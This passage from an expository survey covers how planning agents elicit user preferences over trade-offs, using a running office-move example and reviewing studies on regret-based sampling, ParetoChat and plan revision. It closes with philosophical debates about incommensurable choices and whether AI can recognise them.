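The minimum is over the plans p in the set S, and h(w) is the probability density of the weight w. For each weight, the planner finds the lowest combined cost of any plan in the set, then averages these costs over all weights. A lower average is better. Apart from the change of sign, this average is the expected utility of selection for a principal who makes no mistakes, so it would also favour A and D in the office move.

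A planner that knows nothing about the user's preferences can't compute this average, so it looks for plans that differ as much as possible. Nguyen and colleagues consider three ways to measure this difference. Comparing the actions in each plan is simplest and requires no knowledge of the problem. Comparing the states that each plan passes through works even for plans written in different forms, but the planner has to simulate them. The third way compares causal links, which record how one action makes a later one possible. It captures more of a plan's structure but requires a description of what each action needs and does.

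Showing a varied set of plans assumes that plans that differ in these respects are less likely to be equally good for the user, so the set has a better chance of including one she likes. This assumption can fail. Two office moves that use different removal firms on different days may cost the same and disrupt the staff equally, while two nearly identical plans may differ by a week of work because one moves the servers first.

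Choosing plans for variety can also favour bad ones. If the agent rates each set of three plans by the sum of the distances between their scores, A, D and E tie with A, B and D for the highest total, about 21.8. But B dominates E, and the menu of A, D and E is worth 7.63 to the manager, while A, B and D is worth 7.83. The agent could avoid E by removing dominated plans first, but to do that it has to know which attributes matter.

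Nguyen and colleagues added the difference measures to two existing planners. GP-CSP turns a planning problem of limited length into a set of constraints, and LPG uses estimates of which changes are likely to help to guide its search. LPG became more effective at producing varied sets for large problems. For users with partly known preferences, they extended Metric-LPG, a version that handles numerical costs, and compared several ways of searching for a set with a good ICP value. They also compared these with methods that produce varied sets without using what is known about the user, and judged the results promising. These tests measure the quality of a set by the planner's own formula, so they don't show whether people found plans they liked.

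### Choosing weights by regret

Many robot planners already have a solver that finds the best plan for any fixed weights. The simplest way to get a varied set of plans is to run it with evenly spaced weights, but some runs may return the same plan. In the office move, the weights 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 give D, D, B, A and A, so two of the five runs are wasted.

Botros, Wilde and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, show the same problem with a simulated vehicle that has to balance a short route against a comfortable ride. Evenly spaced weights gave several almost identical routes and left a large gap on the Pareto front. Their method instead looks for K sets of weights that keep the largest regret as small as possible. If a robot uses the plan for weights w′ when the right weights are w, its regret is:

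r(w′ | w) = w · f(s(w′)) − w · f(s(w))

Here s(w) is the best plan for weights w, and f lists its costs. The algorithm repeatedly adds the weights that the current set serves worst. For two objectives, it can find these weights using the same geometry as optimistic linear support, described earlier. In the office move, if it starts from the two extreme weights, it likewise finds D and A first and then adds B.

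This order gives the best pair first, whereas the method that adds plans by average utility starts with B and never finds that pair. But starting with the two extremes doesn't help an agent that can show only one plan. Botros and colleagues' method also can't find C, because it uses weighted sums.

They prove a bound on the remaining regret and extend the method to solvers that return only approximately optimal plans. A second extension, for agents that consider some weights more likely than others, reduces the expected error instead of the largest error. They report that the method clearly outperformed the alternatives they tested on problems such as planning a robot's path and dividing a set of stops among several vehicles.

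Methods that choose plans to minimize the largest regret have a partly different purpose from choosing a menu. A robot can store a hundred plans so that it has a good one ready when it learns its user's weights, and the user doesn't have to read them. Adding a plan never increases the largest regret, so minimizing it gives no reason to stop at two or three. An agent that builds a menu this way has to account for the effort of reading separately.

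### Leaving choices open along the way

The agent can leave part of the choice until later. If two good plans begin with the same steps, as in the multi-option plans of Bryce and colleagues, the principal can choose between them at the point where they diverge. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2022) compute controllers that permit more than one action in some states. They represent the principal's preferences as a range for each weight, partly because different ways of asking the same person tend to produce different weights.

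In their example, a rescue robot has to reach a victim by a short route while avoiding fires. Its user puts a weight between 0.2 and 0.5 on distance and the rest on risk. Two routes are each best for some weights in this range. One averages 6.66 road blocks and 1.12 fire zones, and the other 8.89 blocks and no fire zones. The controller marks the junctions where the robot may go either way. If fire closes one road, the robot can switch to another permitted action without planning again.

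The controller permits as many actions as it can while keeping the average result on each objective within limits. Chen and colleagues set these limits by finding the best plans for the most extreme weights in the user's range, but the limits can still admit dominated plans. In the office move, if w lies between 1/4 and 1/2, the best plans at the two ends are D and B, so any plan that saves 2 to 8 points of money and keeps 6 to 9 points of staff time is acceptable. A plan worth (2, 6) would pass, although B and D both dominate it. A principal who makes a series of permitted choices could therefore end up with the worst acceptable score on both objectives. This can't happen in the rescue example, because only the two good routes are possible.

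The number of open choices grows quickly as preferences become less certain. In a model of a road-surveying drone with 113,901 states, the controller left a choice open in one state when the preference ranges were narrow and in 5,996 states when they were wide. The operator would face only the choices along the drone's actual path, but 5,996 are too many to read in advance. Computing the controller took 15 seconds for the narrow ranges and 44 seconds for the wide ones. Computing time doesn't depend only on the number of states, since a scheduling problem with 12,475 states was still unsolved after an hour.

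Chen and colleagues also tested their controllers on 100 people recruited online. Each participant used four different ways to state preferences about a delivery robot's distance, risk and number of packages collected. The researchers combined the answers into ranges and showed plans for three maps. Participants preferred a plan based on their answers over an arbitrary one 63% of the time.

Participants then compared a single route with a plan that left some choices open, both based on their earlier answers. They found the open plan more informative 71% of the time and more satisfying 56% of the time, but split almost evenly on which they liked better (p = 0.729). The p-value for satisfaction (0.038) overstates the evidence, because the test treated 300 answers as independent although each person gave three. Participants judged pictures of routes on a map and never had to make the choices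 that the open plan left to them.

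## Should the agent ask about priorities or show plans?

An agent that doesn't know how the office manager weighs money against staff time can ask her, or it can show her plans and learn from her reactions. Both take up her time, so the agent needs a way to judge what a question is worth and when to stop.

### When is another question worth asking?

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, describe the standard method, which is a loop. The agent starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each utility function the person might have. It asks a question, updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule, and then either asks again or recommends the plan with the highest average utility. It chooses each question by its expected value of information:

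EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) × V(r) − V₀

V₀ is the average utility of the best plan before the agent asks question q. P(r) is the probability of answer r, and V(r) is the average utility of the best plan after the agent hears r.

In the office move, with every weight w on money equally likely, asking the manager to choose between A and D raises the average from 7.00 to 7.63, so the question is worth 0.63. If she chooses A, w must be above 7/15, and A becomes the best plan on average, at 7.87. B would still be better if w is below 2/3, so asking her to compare A with B is worth another 0.23. If she chooses D instead, asking her to compare D with B is worth another 0.17. An agent that deducts 0.3 for each question should ask only once, while one that deducts 0.1 should ask twice.

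Questions are less valuable if people sometimes answer them incorrectly. If the manager gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, her choice of A makes the agent only 91% sure that w is above 7/15. The first question is then worth 0.26, so it is no longer worth asking at a cost of 0.3.

A question has value only if an answer could change the plan. Once the agent knows that w is above 2/3, A is the best plan, so asking whether w is above 5/6 has no value, even though the answer would halve the remaining range. Vendrov and colleagues make this objection to methods that pick whichever question reduces uncertainty most.

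This rule looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early, but planning the whole sequence of questions is much harder. Even choosing the best single comparison is slow when there are many options, since a million items make about 500 billion pairs. Vendrov and colleagues start from imaginary items, adjust their attributes gradually to make the comparison more informative, and then replace each with the closest real item. They also let the agent ask people to compare just a few attributes at a time, because comparing two complete items can be tiring, and impractical in a spoken conversation.

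### Comparisons, rankings and targets

The agent also has to choose the form of the manager's answers. Each of the four forms below gives the agent different information about the office move.

| Form | What the manager says | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | B is better than A | Conclude that w is below 2/3 |
| Ranking | B, then A, C and D | Conclude that w is between 1/2 and 2/3 |
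| Aspiration levels | She would like 5 for money and 8 for time | Return C, which misses by only 1 |
| NIMBUS | Starting from B, improve time and let money fall to 5 | Return C |

The first two forms help the agent estimate her utility function. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018), the agent estimates the utility of every possible value vector and how uncertain each estimate is, without assuming that utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. With pairwise comparisons, she compares the latest winner with one new plan, so the agent may never learn how the losing plans compare with each other. With rankings, she inserts each new plan into an ordered list. In simulations with five objectives, rankings led to better plans than pairwise comparisons after the same number of questions.

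Real people gained less from ranking. Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who chose among job offers that differed in salary, days working from home and length of probation. Participants followed a written description of someone's preferences and had a minute for each form of question, enough for about 15 pairwise comparisons or 8 to 10 rounds of ranking. The forms led to similar utility. Participants most often preferred ranking, though they felt better understood when answering pairwise comparisons. Sorting offers into groups was the least popular form.

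Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also tried the tool on 75 undominated settings for traffic lights and other controls, with 11 objectives. Both preferred ranking to pairwise comparisons. They needed 8 and 12 rounds of ranking, compared with 22 and 20 pairwise comparisons. They chose the same setting as each other with ranking, but different ones with pairwise comparisons. But both spent less time on whichever method they used second, so practice may explain part of the difference, and two people are too few to show which method gives better decisions.

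With aspiration levels, the manager names the scores she would like, and the agent looks for the plan whose largest shortfall from those scores is smallest, much as in the Chebyshev method. Wierzbicki developed this approach around 1980. But someone who doesn't know what is possible may ask for the best score on everything. If the manager asks for (10, 9), the agent returns B without learning anything about her priorities.

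NIMBUS, which Miettinen developed in the 1990s, starts from an actual plan. The manager puts each objective into one of five classes: improve it as far as possible, improve it to a stated level, keep it as it is, let it worsen to a stated limit, or let it change freely. If she starts from B and lets money change freely to improve staff time, she gets D instead of C. If she insists on saving at least as much money as B does, the agent can't offer her a plan with more staff time, because every such plan saves less.

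People may dislike giving something up at each step. The related method NAUTILUS (2010) avoids this by starting from a plan that is poor on every objective and improving it gradually, so that the person sees which trade-offs become unavoidable. Ceyhan cites a 1997 paper by Korhonen and Wallenius, who noticed that people often end interactive sessions after a few rounds. People may stop because they are satisfied or tired, or because they feel losses more strongly than gains.

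### Putting preferences in ordinary language

ParetoChat, Ceyhan's conversational system, lets the user write something like "this is too expensive, try something faster" instead of answering in a fixed format. One language-model component classifies each message as feedback, a request or both. Another turns each request into settings for an optimiser, such as weights, targets, limits or an order of priority. Other components explain the plan and the settings used to produce it, record the user's reaction, and summarise the session when asked.

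In Ceyhan's example, a user balances the cost of a set of deliveries against the average delivery time. The user asked for a balanced plan and got one that cost €9,000 and averaged 36 minutes. The user then asked for an average closer to 30 minutes and got a plan that averaged 34 minutes and cost €25,000. That was too expensive, so the user asked for something in between. ParetoChat limited the search to the range between the two plans and found one that averaged 35 minutes and cost €14,000. The user could now see that the first minute saved costs €5,000 and the second €11,000, without having given either objective a weight.

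Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and an aspiration-level method, running each 30 times on each of four types of problem. A simulated decision maker could make up to 15 requests and received a score for each plan it saw, but didn't know the value function behind the scores. That function was either a weighted sum or a curved function that penalised large shortfalls from the ideal more heavily.

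| Value function | Method | Average number of plans examined | Runs that found the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | ParetoChat | 5.3 to 6.1 | 41 of 120 |
| Weighted sum | NIMBUS | 10.5 to 17.8 | 42 of 120 |
| Weighted sum | Aspiration levels | 9.5 to 19.5 | 47 of 120 |
| Curved | ParetoChat | 5.4 to 6.6 | 29 of 120 |
| Curved | NIMBUS | 10.6 to 20.9 | 38 of 120 |
| Curved | Aspiration levels | 8.7 to 25.0 | 56 of 120 |

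Runs that missed the best plan usually came close. ParetoChat's average loss on any type of problem was at most 6.5% of the gap between the best and worst plans on the front. ParetoChat showed fewer plans partly because it returns one plan per request, while the other methods can return several. All three needed about the same number of requests, between six and nine on average, so ParetoChat leaves people with fewer plans to read but doesn't shorten the conversation.

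It also takes about four to five minutes of computing per session, while the older methods took at most a minute and a half. When Ceyhan had the simulated decision maker continue for at least 15 rounds on problems with three objectives, the number of runs that found the best plan rose from 1 to 9 out of 30, and the decision maker examined about 11 plans instead of 6.

Ceyhan works for the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway and also tried the system on past data from its courier dispatch. The three objectives were to reduce late deliveries, late pickups and the time couriers spent travelling to restaurants. In one city, with 349 orders and 284 couriers, the user started with a balanced plan and then asked for the extremes. Minimising delivery delay gave 144 minutes of delay and 381 minutes of travel to restaurants, while minimising travel gave 368 minutes of delay and 286 of travel. When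 the user asked for something in between, the system produced a plan with 177 minutes of delay and 329 of travel.

A session for another city went less well. The user wanted the lowest possible delivery delay, but ParetoChat gave it a weight of 0.8, which still traded it off against the other objectives, and returned a plan with 288 minutes of delay. The user asked how low the delay could go, and ParetoChat used the same weights again. When the user repeated the question, ParetoChat raised the weight to 0.9 and got 285 minutes. The settings matched the request only after the user asked for the "lexicographic method", which minimises one objective before considering the others. The previous plan dominated the resulting one, which had the same delivery delay and travel time but more pickup delay.

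ParetoChat displays its settings so that users can catch such errors. But this user had to know a technical term to correct the error, and the system was meant to make such knowledge unnecessary.

### When the request rules out good plans

Even a correct translation can leave out plans the user would like. Someone who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might accept a lower rating if the meals cost less than half as much. She can't say in advance how much lower, because that depends on which restaurants are available. A planner that treats 3.8 as a strict rule won't show her the cheaper restaurants rated below it.

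*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can fix such requests before planning. The agent receives a list of conditions, such as a budget and a minimum rating, and can change them after interacting with the user. It can also add exceptions, such as accepting restaurants rated at least 3.3 if meals average under $30. A separate planner then looks for a plan that meets the revised conditions.

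The researchers adapted 88 travel requests and 87 shopping requests from existing tests and gave each one a simulated user with six hidden preferences. A strength on one attribute could make up for a weakness on another, except that the user rejected any plan that broke one fixed condition. Otherwise, the user accepted any plan that was at most slightly worse than the best one the original request allowed. The agent could receive up to ten pieces of feedback, each either an answer to a question or a judgement of a plan. Looking through the options did not count towards this limit. A language model put the user's verdicts into words without revealing any numbers.

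Because the hidden preferences determine the verdict on every possible plan, the researchers could score a revised list of conditions without running the planner. Recall is the share of acceptable plans that the conditions allow, and precision is the share of allowed plans that are acceptable. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a user would accept ten plans, and the conditions allow eight plans, four of which are acceptable. Precision is 50%, recall is 40%, and F1 is 44%. Conditions that allow everything have a recall of 100%, but if few of the plans are acceptable, precision and F1 are close to zero. Zhang and colleagues also give more weight to plans that the user would clearly accept or clearly reject than to borderline ones. F1 was a good guide to whether the planner would find an acceptable plan. When the planner found one with one set of conditions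 but not with another for the same trip, the successful set had the higher F1 87% of the time.

To check the simulated users, the researchers asked 20 students to choose plans for travellers described in short profiles. Each student compared six pairs of plans, in which one plan met the original request and the other didn't. Students chose the second plan 70% of the time when it made up for this with something the traveller valued, but only 18% of the time when it offered something the traveller didn't care about. Most students agreed with the simulated user in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. This supports the way the simulated users judge plans, but the students weren't choosing for themselves and didn't talk to an agent.

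The researchers then tested 14 agent systems on the travel requests and eight on the shopping requests. Each system combined a language model with software that let it use tools. For comparison, the researchers also added one correct trade-off to each original request.

| Test | Highest recall of any agent system | Recall with one correct trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 32% | 54% |
| Shopping | 13% | 53% |

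Adding the missing trade-off made a large difference to the final plan. For travel, the planner found an acceptable plan in 12% of cases with the original requests, 55% with the correct trade-off added, and 10% to 47% with the agents' revisions. For shopping, adding the trade-off raised the success rate from 26% to 38% with one planner and from 22% to 57% with another.

On the travel requests, about three quarters of the agents' actions were questions or checks they made without the user, and only a tenth involved showing the user a plan. To find out whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues gave one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, four sets of instructions for these requests. The scores below are averages over the 88 cases.

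| Instructions | Precision | Recall | F1 | Acceptable plan found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original request) | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% |
| Ask about preferences | 14.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22% |
| Revise without the user | 6.9 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Show single plans that break the current conditions | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 35% |
| Show pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 14.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 26% |
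| None (correct trade-off added) | 26.5 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 55% |

Showing single plans raised F1 by 9.7 points compared with asking about priorities (95% confidence interval 5 to 15). With another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 11.2 points.

One trip from Newark to Savannah shows how the two approaches differed. The request set a budget of $1,400 and limited restaurants to an average of two cuisines each, although the user cared much more about the price of meals. Only 20 of about 7.4 million possible plans met the request, while the user would have accepted 51,915. The agent that asked questions learned that she preferred fewer cuisines, which was true but unhelpful, and it used all ten units without changing any conditions. The agent that showed plans found that she accepted some with more cuisines and a slightly higher total cost. It loosened both limits, and the planner then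 found a plan for $1,514 that she accepted.

### How strong is the case for showing plans?

Zhang and colleagues built every case to contain a hidden trade-off and dropped requests where they couldn't find a suitable one. This favours showing plans that break the request. Such plans only waste people's time if they have already stated everything that matters to them. The study therefore shows what an agent can do about a hidden trade-off, but not how often real requests contain one.

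The agent that asked questions was also at a disadvantage because it could ask only which direction the user preferred on one attribute or how important that attribute was. The instructions ruled out questions about exact limits or trade-offs, such as whether the user would accept a rating of 3.3 if meals cost half as much. People may find such questions hard to answer before seeing real options, but the experiment didn't test this. It also counted judging a whole itinerary as one unit, the same as giving a short answer about a single attribute, though reading the itinerary would take a real person longer.

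Showing plans didn't beat every alternative either. Gemini 3.6 Flash led the planner to an acceptable plan in 31% to 36% of cases when it could choose its own approach, about the same as the 35% when told to show single plans. Its F1 nearly doubled, but it loosened the conditions so much that they also let in many bad plans. Most of the benefit came early. One judgement doubled the original success rate, which levelled off after about four units, though recall kept rising. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with plans outside the request, then using the remaining feedback to rule out plans the user would reject.

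Showing pairs of plans to test a trade-off could combine high recall with high precision, but the agent has to guess the right trade-off. It ended with a meaningful trade-off in only 28 of 88 cases, and in those its F1 was 20.1, compared with 23.7 for the correct trade-off. In the other 60 cases, it did worse than the agent that showed single plans.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from a different kind of simulation, in which users start with vague intentions that become more definite as a language model presents options. According to Zhang and colleagues, asking failed in these experiments when users didn't yet know what they wanted. But *DiscoverLLM* evaluates the finished product, so it doesn't separate the quality of the agent's questions from its ability to carry out the work.

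Some commercial agents already check with the user before a long task. OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research agents, which search for sources and write reports, confirm the request or propose a research plan that the user can revise (Zhang and colleagues cite company pages from 2024 and 2025). This lets the user catch a misunderstanding before the work begins. But a plan that follows the request closely won't include a better option that the request excluded. In the travel experiment, the gains came from plans that broke the user's stated conditions.

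### Acting first and switching later

When a task repeats, the agent can skip the questions, carry out one plan, and switch to another stored plan if the principal is unhappy with the results. If the agent uses a network that takes the objectives' weights as input, it can switch by changing those weights.

Suppose the agent plans a similar office move every month, and the manager accurately reports whether the last one cost too much money or took too much staff time. The agent starts with B and switches to A or D if she complains. Compared with the best plan for her, it loses an average of 0.83 points in the first month and nothing after that. Asking her to choose between A and D at the start would cut the first month's loss to 0.20, so the question is worth 0.63 points, the same as for a single move. Without feedback, the agent could repeat the wrong plan every month, and the question would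 be worth about 7.6 points over a year.

The manager can now judge a move she has been through rather than a pair of predicted scores. But the agent can't undo the first move, and bad luck can make a good plan look bad. If the movers happen to damage a server, she may complain about a plan that usually works well. The agent should treat one complaint as uncertain evidence about her priorities, just as it would treat an answer that might be mistaken. If switching plans is expensive, it needs more evidence before it switches.

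*Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that repeatedly washes and dries dishes. It can dry them quickly on a high rack, with more risk of dropping a fragile jar, or more slowly and safely on the floor. Before each run, the robot uses its current cost estimates to compute the plans on the Pareto front and picks one. Afterwards, it updates the estimates with the time and risk it measured. All the plans complete the task and meet any safety requirements included in it, so trying a new one affects only the costs.

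Before the robot starts work, Amorese and colleagues require the user to state a preference as a normal distribution over the costs. The centre marks the result the user wants, and the spread shows how far the robot may depart from it to learn about other plans. A restaurant might centre the distribution on fast, riskier service for a busy evening and on slower, safer service for a quiet one. The robot learns the costs of its plans but not the user's preferences, so a user who disliked the last run would have to change the distribution herself.

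## What if there is no settled preference to discover?

Questions and sample plans help an agent only if the principal has a preference to uncover. Suppose the agent asks the office manager to choose between A (10, 2) and D (2, 9), and she replies that neither seems better. She may mean that they are equally good, or she may have no ranking of the two. If she has no ranking, the agent could keep asking and never find one.

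### Telling a tie from a hard choice

The agent can find out which she means by improving one of the plans slightly. Suppose the removal firm offers A+, a new version of A that keeps 3 points of staff time for the same price. The manager is sure that A+ is better than A. If A and D were equally good, A+ would also be better than D. So if she still has no preference between A+ and D, A and D are not equally good. Neither is better than the other, so they are incommensurable.

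Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and making the legal career slightly more attractive doesn't settle the choice.

Incommensurability is a relation between plans, not between objectives. Money and staff time are different kinds of things in every comparison, yet the manager easily ranks B above C.

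### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Philosophers disagree about what explains answers like the manager's. They have four main candidates.

| Explanation | How A and D compare |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equally good, but she can't tell which |
| Vagueness | "Better" has no sharp boundary, so it is neither true nor false that A is better |
| Incomparability | No comparison between them is possible |
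| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good |

If the manager is only ignorant, more facts should help. An agent can check this by telling her everything it knows about each plan, such as how long the network would be down, before it concludes that she has no ranking. But Goodman (2021) defends an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang that ignorance can't explain every case, in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose someone has tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and cares only about which tastes better to her. She seems to have nothing left to learn, but she may still prefer neither, even after whipped cream has improved the pie. To explain this by ignorance, one would have to say that she can be wrong about her own tastes.

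On the vagueness view, "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. The philosopher John Broome has argued that this vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, though critics have found counterexamples to the principle he relies on. The small-improvement test can't decide the issue because, as *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out, a person facing a borderline case might also fail to prefer A+ to D.

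Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, thinks the first three explanations all wrongly assume that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good. She proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", and supports it with a chain of small changes. In the office move, we could reduce D's staff time half a point at a time until it scores (2, 2). A dominates that plan, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. If so, A is comparable with every plan in the chain, including D. Her own example compares Mozart's creativity with that of a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last.

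This argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is vague, so the chain may lead from clear cases to unclear ones without any single step looking wrong. *Parity and Comparability* adds that Chang's principle may assume what she wants to prove. The case for parity is therefore weaker than the case for some kind of incommensurability, which requires only the manager's answers about A, A+ and D.

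The choice of explanation could still affect what an agent may do. Chang says in *Human in the Loop!* that under ignorance, vagueness or incomparability, the comparison between the options doesn't rule out a coin toss. When the options are on a par, she thinks the comparison itself never justifies a coin toss, though an outside reason such as saving time might. She thinks the person should make a commitment instead. The manager might commit to being a boss who protects her staff's time, which would give her a new reason to choose D.

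Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that parity would be especially awkward for robots because it isn't transitive. A+ may be on a par with D, and D with A, although A+ is better than A. But the same pattern arises with incomparable plans, so an agent has to deal with it even if Chang is wrong. An agent that treats the lack of a preference as permission to swap plans could replace A+ with D and later D with A. Neither swap goes against the manager's preferences, but she ends up with a worse plan than she started with. To prevent this, the agent can remember which plans she has given up and refuse to move her to any plan worse than one of them.

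### Several utility functions for one person

Economists have a way to represent preferences with gaps. Standard theory assumes that a person can rank every pair of options. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, drop this assumption. They still require her preferences among lotteries to be transitive and continuous, and to stay the same when both options are mixed with the same third lottery. They prove that such preferences always correspond to a set U of utility functions:

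X is at least as good as Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U.

So X is better only if no function in the set ranks Y higher and at least one ranks X higher. If the functions disagree, the person has no ranking. Suppose the manager's set contains the weighted sum for every w from 0.3 to 0.7:

| Plan | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| A+ | 5.1 | 7.9 |
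| B | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| C | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| D | 6.9 | 4.1 |

The agent only needs to check the two ends of the range, because the difference between two plans' scores is linear in w. At both ends, A+ beats A and B beats C. But D beats both A and A+ at one end and loses to both at the other, so the manager's answers fit the small-improvement test. A would have to keep about 3.6 more points of staff time to be at least as good as D at every weight.

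Unlike the uncertainty about w in earlier sections, the set has no probabilities. If the agent treated every weight between 0.3 and 0.7 as equally likely, the plans' averages would be the same as for the full range from 0 to 1, so the agent would again carry out B. This makes sense if the manager has one of these weights and the agent doesn't know which. If she has no single weight, the agent has added the probabilities itself. She may still choose B, but A and D are equally consistent with her preferences.

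An incommensurable pair of options also doesn't make every decision hard. If the weight ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6, the manager still has no ranking of A and D, but B is better than both at every weight in that range.

Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that a range of values can't represent parity. Ranges do lose information. For example, A's scores run from 4.4 to 7.6 and A+'s from 5.1 to 7.9, and because these ranges overlap, they don't show on their own that A+ is better. Comparing plans one utility function at a time avoids this particular problem and fits Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, in which two things are on a par when a person may reasonably prefer either.

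### Can a planner recognise a hard choice?

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't identify incommensurable options. An agent that maximises a weighted sum gives every plan a number, so it can rank one plan above another or rank them equal, but it can't represent them as incommensurable. With w = 1/2, A scores 6 and D scores 5.5, so the agent ranks A higher whatever the manager thinks.

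A Pareto front leaves A and D unranked whatever a person's preferences are. In Wang's example, a shopper chooses between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other. One shopper may be exactly indifferent, another may prefer the first bundle, and a third may have no ranking, but the front is the same for all three. The front can also include two options that nobody would find hard to compare, such as Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

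Both points are sound, but they don't show that planners in general can't identify a hard choice. A planner can store a range of weights, as Chen and colleagues' robot planner did, and report any pair of options that the range leaves unranked. Wang replies that such methods treat the range as uncertainty about a single correct set of weights, whereas in a hard choice no set is uniquely correct. The calculation can be the same under either interpretation, but the interpretation affects what the agent should do next. Another question may help to find the correct weights if they exist, but otherwise it may only push the manager into inventing some.

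Language models complicate matters because they can readily describe a choice as hard. Wang thinks the models are only playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text, which is less convincing for an agent that books the removal firm itself. Even so, describing a choice as hard doesn't show that the agent can distinguish it from a tie. An even split in its answers doesn't show this either. If a model picks A over D half the time, the two plans may be equally good, the model may be uncertain, or it may have no ranking. Repeating the test with A+ could help rule out a tie, but not uncertainty.

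### What goes wrong when the agent can't tell

Wang describes three resulting problems. The blockage problem is that designers need exact weights, but no single set is correct, even if everyone agrees about the values involved. Wang's example is the allocation of donated livers in the United States. Offering a liver over a wider area gives the sickest patients a fairer chance but lengthens transport. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible policies, including one that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. They identified the policies that others dominated and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

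The liver example also suggests a way around the problem. Once policymakers have chosen a rule, a computer can apply it without recognising any hard choices. The policymakers still have to make the hard choice, but only once instead of for every liver.

Wang's untrustworthiness problem starts from Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. If he had found the choice easy, we might have thought something was wrong with him. Wang expects people to feel the same suspicion towards an agent that never finds a choice hard. But the student's ease would worry us because of what it suggested about his love for his mother, and a planner's speed suggests nothing similar. Wang also accepts that people have long used ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices. Experiments could test whether users trust agents less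 for this reason, but Wang doesn't offer any.

The unreliability problem has the strongest support. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while thinking the choice over. Records of choices don't show which. Suppose the manager has no ranking of A and D and picks A on a whim. An agent that assumes she has a fixed weight will conclude that w is above 7/15 and then favour A over every other plan. If she picks D next time, she will look irrational to the agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves this for people whom an agent forces to choose between incomparable options.

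Developers could add an "incommensurable" button to their surveys, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Relying on a few trained experts instead would make the results less representative. This is a serious obstacle for a developer who needs answers from a whole population. But an agent with one principal can ask her about A, A+ and D, and she doesn't need to know the word "incommensurable".

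### Letting several scoring rules vote

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent prefers a plan if every model scores it highest, and classifies the choice as hard if the results differ. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking. Wang's proposal is in effect a practical version of the set of utility functions. Wang has not tested it and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model.

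The fruit example shows a weakness in this approach. Suppose two reward models give apples and oranges different relative weights. Both models can rate two bundles as equally good only if the bundles contain the same number of apples and the same number of oranges, so they can never agree that 3 apples with 4 oranges is exactly as good as 1 apple with 7 oranges. The agent would therefore classify the indifferent shopper's choice as hard, even though the approach was meant to distinguish indifference from incommensurability. Different options can tie under both models if the utility functions are curved or there are three or more objectives, but the designer has to choose models that allow for such ties.

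Somebody also has to decide how much the models should differ. If the weights range from 0.3 to 0.7, A needs about 3.6 more points of staff time to match D at every weight, but if they range from 0.4 to 0.6, it needs only about 1.7. The manager may be no better at stating the limits of her range than at stating a single weight. Her responses to a series of small improvements could give the agent rough limits, but those limits won't be sharp if her preferences are vague.

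### Handing the choice back

When a machine recognises a hard choice, Chang wants it to stop and wait for a person to decide. She calls this the parity model of AI, according to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024). The machine could find one option better, worse or equally good, or return a fourth result that passes the decision to a human.

Goodman goes further and argues that only people can settle such choices, because doing so requires a commitment that no objective function can supply. One of his examples is a hiring algorithm that has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three widely used conditions generally can't all be met at once. Goodman concludes that some of the definitions are on a par.

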